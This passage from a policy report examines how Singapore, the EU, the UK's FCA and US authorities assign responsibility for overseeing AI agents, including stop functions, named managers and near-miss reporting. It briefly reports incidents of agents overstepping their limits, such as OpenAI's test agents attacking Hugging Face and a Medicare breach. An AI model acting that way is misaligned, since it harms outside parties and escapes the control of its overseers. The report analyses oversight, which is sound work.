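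The main objection to a voluntary framework is that careless firms can ignore it. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 7 October that existing regulations, including incident-reporting rules, already apply to agents. He encouraged private firms to take "appropriate care and responsibility", according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. The government is also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. Teo's examples included closer regulatory oversight and independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work. The case studies lack such evidence. Other governments have already made some duties binding.

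The framework is also limited because it addresses organisations that deploy agents, whereas the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach happened while a developer was testing its own models. It gives little advice on notifying outsiders harmed by an agent, and a firm in OpenAI's position in August would have found no deadline for doing so. Tan invited frontier model developers to take more responsibility for identifying risks early and correcting any harm, but did not announce a requirement.

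*How human should an AI agent seem?*, a commentary in The Business Times, objects that Singapore's guardrails cover what agents can do but not the personas they present to people. IMDA advises firms to tell users when they are dealing with an agent and notes that human-like design can influence the people who oversee agents, but it suggests no limits on such design. This matters for automation bias because a reviewer may find it harder to reject a request from an agent that seems like a friendly colleague.

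It is also still difficult to establish whom an agent represents. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it. On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, raised the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, replied that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards. The refund agent's separate account will identify it to the shop's own payment service, but until such standards exist, another company's system may have no reliable way to check who sent it.

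## Legal and official requirements on organisations in the EU, the UK and the United States

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but governments elsewhere have made some of the same organisational steps compulsory, or at least risky to skip. A European Union law imposes duties for certain uses of AI. The UK's financial regulator applies older rules that make named managers responsible for what their part of a firm does. In the United States, the White House has relied on a pledge by companies, while some states have passed laws.

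### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its main organisational duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, such as recruiting and managing workers, judging individuals' creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, or parts of policing and border control. AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, is also high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to check that product.

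The office purchasing agent falls outside both groups, even though it could empty the company's account. Replit's agent and Amazon's Kiro probably fall outside them too. The classification depends on what a system could do to people's health, safety and rights, and only loosely on how freely it acts.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does a narrow or preparatory task within a listed use, such as converting CVs into a single format. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks job applicants using their personal data.

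General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a company buys an agent for ordinary office work, and a manager asks it to pick the ten best applicants for a job. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The manager may not realise this. Blocking the agent's access to applicants' files would prevent such a change more reliably than a memo to staff.

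The Act also excludes most of developers' pre-release testing, so the high-risk duties would not have covered OpenAI's hacking test in July. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

Suppose the 200-person company now buys a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks them and sends rejections. Four articles of the Act each cover part of the work of controlling it.

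Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, test the system against thresholds set beforehand, and keep reviewing the results. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform the deployer and, where necessary, train them. If the agent tends to mark down people who took time off to raise children, the provider could hide employment dates from it. An alert for uneven rejection rates would be a weaker measure, and a warning in the manual would be weaker still.

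Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small provider can do this more simply than a large one.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

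| Part of oversight | Provider of the recruiting agent | Company that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Builds a stop function that leaves the system in a safe state | Gives somebody the authority to use it |
| Reversing a decision | Lets a person override a rejection | Trains that person and supports her in doing so |
| Noticing faults | Explains the agent's limits and the danger of trusting it too readily | Monitors it; if it may be dangerous, suspends it and tells the provider and the authorities |
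| Keeping records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

The stop function works only if the provider builds in a stop button and the deployer gives someone the authority to press it. Dividing duties this way also narrows the gap between knowledge and control in AI supply chains, because the provider has to pass on the weaknesses it knows of in the system and the deployer has to report what goes wrong in use.

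The EU AI Act is much less specific about how much attention oversight requires, and Article 26 sets no minimum. If 300 people apply for a job and the agent proposes to reject 240 of them, a personnel officer with one eight-hour day has two minutes to review each rejection. A regulator could argue that two minutes is not the "necessary support" the article requires, but a company won't know in advance how much time would be enough.

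Article 9 has a similar weakness because it covers only foreseeable risks, and an agent may cause harm that no reasonable provider would have foreseen. The duty to reduce risks by design helps, as the £500 cap did for the purchasing agent.

Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

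### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late.

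The lack of a standard is a reasonable ground for delay, because it is hard to design a system to be "effectively overseen" without one. But the delay also lets a provider sell a recruiting agent for another year without meeting these duties. The Act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model inside an agent may well count as such a change, so a company that buys an agent now should ask who will check whether later changes are significant.

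### A named manager who answers for an agent

UK financial firms have no such waiting period. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA created no new regime for agents. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, had told Reuters a year earlier that the regulator would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

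One of those rules is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of them, the FCA can act against her personally, but it has to prove that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. She is therefore not automatically liable when an AI agent causes one.

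PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* argues that a senior manager cannot personally inspect every agent, and recommends a central function to set standards and test controls. PA Consulting sells this kind of advice. For example, if a bank's agent pays 20,000 customers' bills a day and one morning pays 300 of them twice, the head of retail banking could not have seen those payments. The paper also argues that accountability should not move to the technology department. This seems right, because the head of retail banking decides whether an agent handles customers' bills at all.

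She would need to have taken reasonable steps before that morning. She could show that she had asked what happens if the agent pays a bill twice, that staff had tested this and the payment service had blocked the second payment, and that the on-call team could stop the agent without calling her. If she had approved the agent based on a supplier's presentation, she would have little evidence. Most of her evidence comes from logs and test results, so personal accountability also depends on the system's architecture.

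Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* says that reasonable steps could be hard to prove, and that most, if not all, senior managers are likely to have some AI oversight in their statements. If ten managers share that oversight, a bank also needs to record which of them can halt an agent that works across several departments.

In its November statement, the FCA asks firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). For the bill-paying agent, a real-time control would block the second payment rather than report it the next day. A stress situation might be a morning when a million customers try to move their savings at once and the monitoring software is overloaded.

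Firms stay responsible when they buy an agent from a supplier. According to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, the FCA also wants them to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept payments the agent orders. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's advice to the public is that they can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set beforehand. The purchasing company had the same options with its £300 checkpoint and £500 cap.

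A technology company that lets its agent arrange loans or make payments may need authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, however it describes itself. Penalties for breaking the rules include fines, public censure, prosecution, and bans on individuals working in regulated roles.

### The gap between responsibility and control

Reed and colleagues conclude that holding managers responsible in this way may become "increasingly unworkable". The regime assumes that managers can foresee and control the effects of their firm's activities, and agents weaken both assumptions. Legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine is not absolute either, since it depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions people took. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm as the main responsible party but also extend regulation to the developers and integrators who shape the risk.

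The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance, which reported in July 2026. The review recognised that AI could make decisions for which the regulator could identify nobody responsible. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review expected the Senior Managers Regime to come under increasing pressure as AI systems start to act for firms and consumers. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the review still found that the overall framework "remains sound". The firms the review consulted wanted clarity about the existing rules more than new ones.

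Both views could be right for different agents. When an agent drafts a letter that an employee sends, the manager's position has hardly changed. When an agent moves money by itself, she can still foresee that it might pay the wrong amount, even if she cannot foresee why, and she can cap the amount. Her position is weakest when no simple limit would prevent the harm. For example, an agent might slowly steer customers towards unsuitable savings accounts while each transfer looks normal, and only monitoring customers' results over time would reveal this.

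A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes the review's further concern that many firms rely on similar models and suppliers, so one faulty update could spread through the financial system. No single manager can solve this problem, since managers at competing banks might each take every reasonable step and still face the same failure on the same day.

### The FCA's October examples

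Five weeks before its November statement, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of what firms were doing well and badly in governance, resilience and the treatment of consumers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that it contains 20 short case studies and stresses that the examples create no new requirements. Supervisors will probably still have them in mind when they visit firms.

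In some of the poor examples described in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps. OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer, when what its staff had noticed about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed to know.

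One firm had to redesign its product when a supplier retired the model it was built on, while another had built its service so that it could change providers. As an example of good practice, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions a firm with an independent ethics panel that reviews proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel can reject a bad proposal, but it can't notice that an approved agent has since gained new permissions. An inventory of agents can help catch such changes, and the FCA encourages firms to keep one, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

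### Reporting failures that almost happened

The FCA also plans to collect reports of agents that nearly caused harm. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) said that the rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) quotes her as calling near-miss reporting "a regulatory priority".

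Firms already report operational incidents to the FCA. In one year, 98% of the incidents reported related to technology and cyber problems, according to the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. A near-miss differs from these incidents because nobody has lost anything. If the bill-paying agent tries to pay 300 bills twice and the payment service blocks the duplicates, customers never notice. But another bank may use the same agent without that check, and reporting the near-miss would give the FCA a chance to warn that bank. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems starts only once harm has occurred.

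The usefulness of the reports depends largely on which near-misses the FCA counts as significant. If every blocked payment counted, a bank with good controls would file thousands of reports, making the useful ones hard to find. If each firm decided for itself, a firm that monitors its agents closely would report more than one that barely monitors them, and might appear less safe. The FCA could reduce this problem by judging firms on how they respond to near-misses, not on how many they report.

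The duty would also be limited to the financial sector, so it would not cover the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, even though that was a near-miss in the ordinary sense.

### What two surveys found about oversight

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance, which Legal 500 summarises. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. Most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% of the 105, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

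The hardest case for the Senior Managers Regime is still rare among the firms that answered, so the FCA has some time to prepare. The more common risk today is that an employee carries out whatever the agent suggests. These firms may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the sector, so the results may not apply to other firms.

Most firms had formal arrangements for governing AI, but controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. This is a poor balance for agents, because suppliers can change the underlying model after deployment. For the most important systems bought from outside, 81% of respondents relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Contracts are useful, and some of these firms may also run their own tests. But in its October examples, the FCA criticised firms that accepted assurances without testing them. Anthropic made the same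 mistake with Irregular's test environment.

A larger survey, reported by Market Business News, also covers businesses outside finance. In September, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM. They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits if executives conclude that their governance is lagging.

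| Finding in IBM's survey | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 80% of respondents |
| The organisation changed its AI governance policy in response | 40% of those with such an incident, or about 32% of all respondents |
| Agents will have some autonomy over decisions by 2027 | 75% of respondents |
| Governance is designed to scale as the organisation deploys more agents | 37% of respondents |

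IBM's definition of an incident includes everything from agent failures to wrong decisions and data leaks, so the 80% is not a rate of disasters. An organisation that left its policy alone may have repaired the software instead, which could have been the better response. Executives can also report only the incidents they hear about, so a low figure could have reflected poor escalation and been more worrying than a high one.

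The last two rows are the most relevant to agents. Even if IBM's interest inflated the gap between them somewhat, many large organisations seem to expect agents to make decisions before the organisations have the staff and procedures to oversee them.

### An accord, an audit law and a gap in the United States

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

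OpenAI already had a board committee on safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A committee can act only on what it is told, so the accord's internal controls would have to include a rule about which alerts staff must escalate. A company that breaks a public promise takes some legal risk, because US law prohibits misleading the public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on that kind of argument.

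Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is too slow to catch a decision like OpenAI's restart of its test on 7 July. But it could find a lasting gap, such as the missing monitor on OpenAI's evaluations, if the auditor asks which work nobody monitors rather than checking only the work the company lists.

The model risk guidance that US federal bank regulators revised in April 2026 does not cover agentic AI. Model risk is the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused, and banks manage it by assigning staff who did not build the model to check it before and during use. Banks must still operate safely under general rules, but they lack an agreed method for agents like the one they have for credit-scoring formulas. The UK's FCA, by contrast, told firms that existing rules apply to agentic AI and asked them to work out how.

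In November a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior post at the US Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account. She took no definite position and cited "a lot of unanswered questions", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Some banks already hold customers liable if they give an agent access to their accounts.

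The Bank Policy Institute argues in the same report that risk management for agents is not "sufficiently developed" and that agents should not yet have access to accounts. It represents banks, which would rather not pay for such losses and may also prefer customers to keep using the banks' own apps. But the technical worry is real. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, warned on 16 November that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Until banks can confirm this, a rule that makes either side liable would punish people for something they cannot check.

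| Measure | Who it applies to | Force | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, with fines | From 2 December 2027; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| FCA's statement and examples | UK financial firms and their senior managers | No new rules, but the FCA enforces existing ones | Now |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
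| Illinois's SB 315 | AI developers | State law | Annual audits from 2028 |
| US guidance on model risk | Banks, but not their agentic AI | Supervisory guidance | April 2026 |

### Do these duties produce control or paperwork?

A firm could meet many of these requirements with documents. The bank might have a policy on agents, a named manager, an inventory, minutes of a quarterly meeting and a signed assurance from its supplier, while its check for double payments has been broken since March. Those documents could all be accurate. Personal liability may add to the paperwork, because a manager who fears an investigation has good reason to collect evidence that she asked questions, whether or not the answers changed anything.

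The Bank of England and FCA survey gives the objection some support. Formal governance was common in the firms that replied, but monitoring after deployment lagged behind earlier checks. Monitoring is a continuing expense, unlike writing a policy.

The FCA's approach is more developed than the EU's. It expects firms to show results for customers, not just that a procedure exists. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA, in its October examples, warns against human review that gives false comfort or becomes a box-ticking exercise. The FCA also says it will keep assessing agent-based services as they develop, and it lets firms try out AI systems with its supervisors through AI Live Testing. In the EU, the Act requires that people be able to stop the system and that the provider test it against thresholds set in advance. An auditor can check both by stopping the system and running the tests.

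An expectation about outcomes is harder to satisfy with a document than an expectation to have a policy. But it works only if supervisors look at the systems themselves, and most of what a firm sends a regulator is written. The FCA told Parliament in October that it is not asking for new powers over AI, so any change will have to come from how its supervisors use their existing powers.

Supervisors could start with the same kind of test as the purchasing company's £501 order. A supervisor visiting the bank could ask an employee to submit a dummy bill twice and check whether the payment service refuses the second payment. She could then time how long the on-call team takes to stop the agent. If the bank needs a week to arrange these tests, she would learn about a delay that she could not have found by reading its policy on agents.
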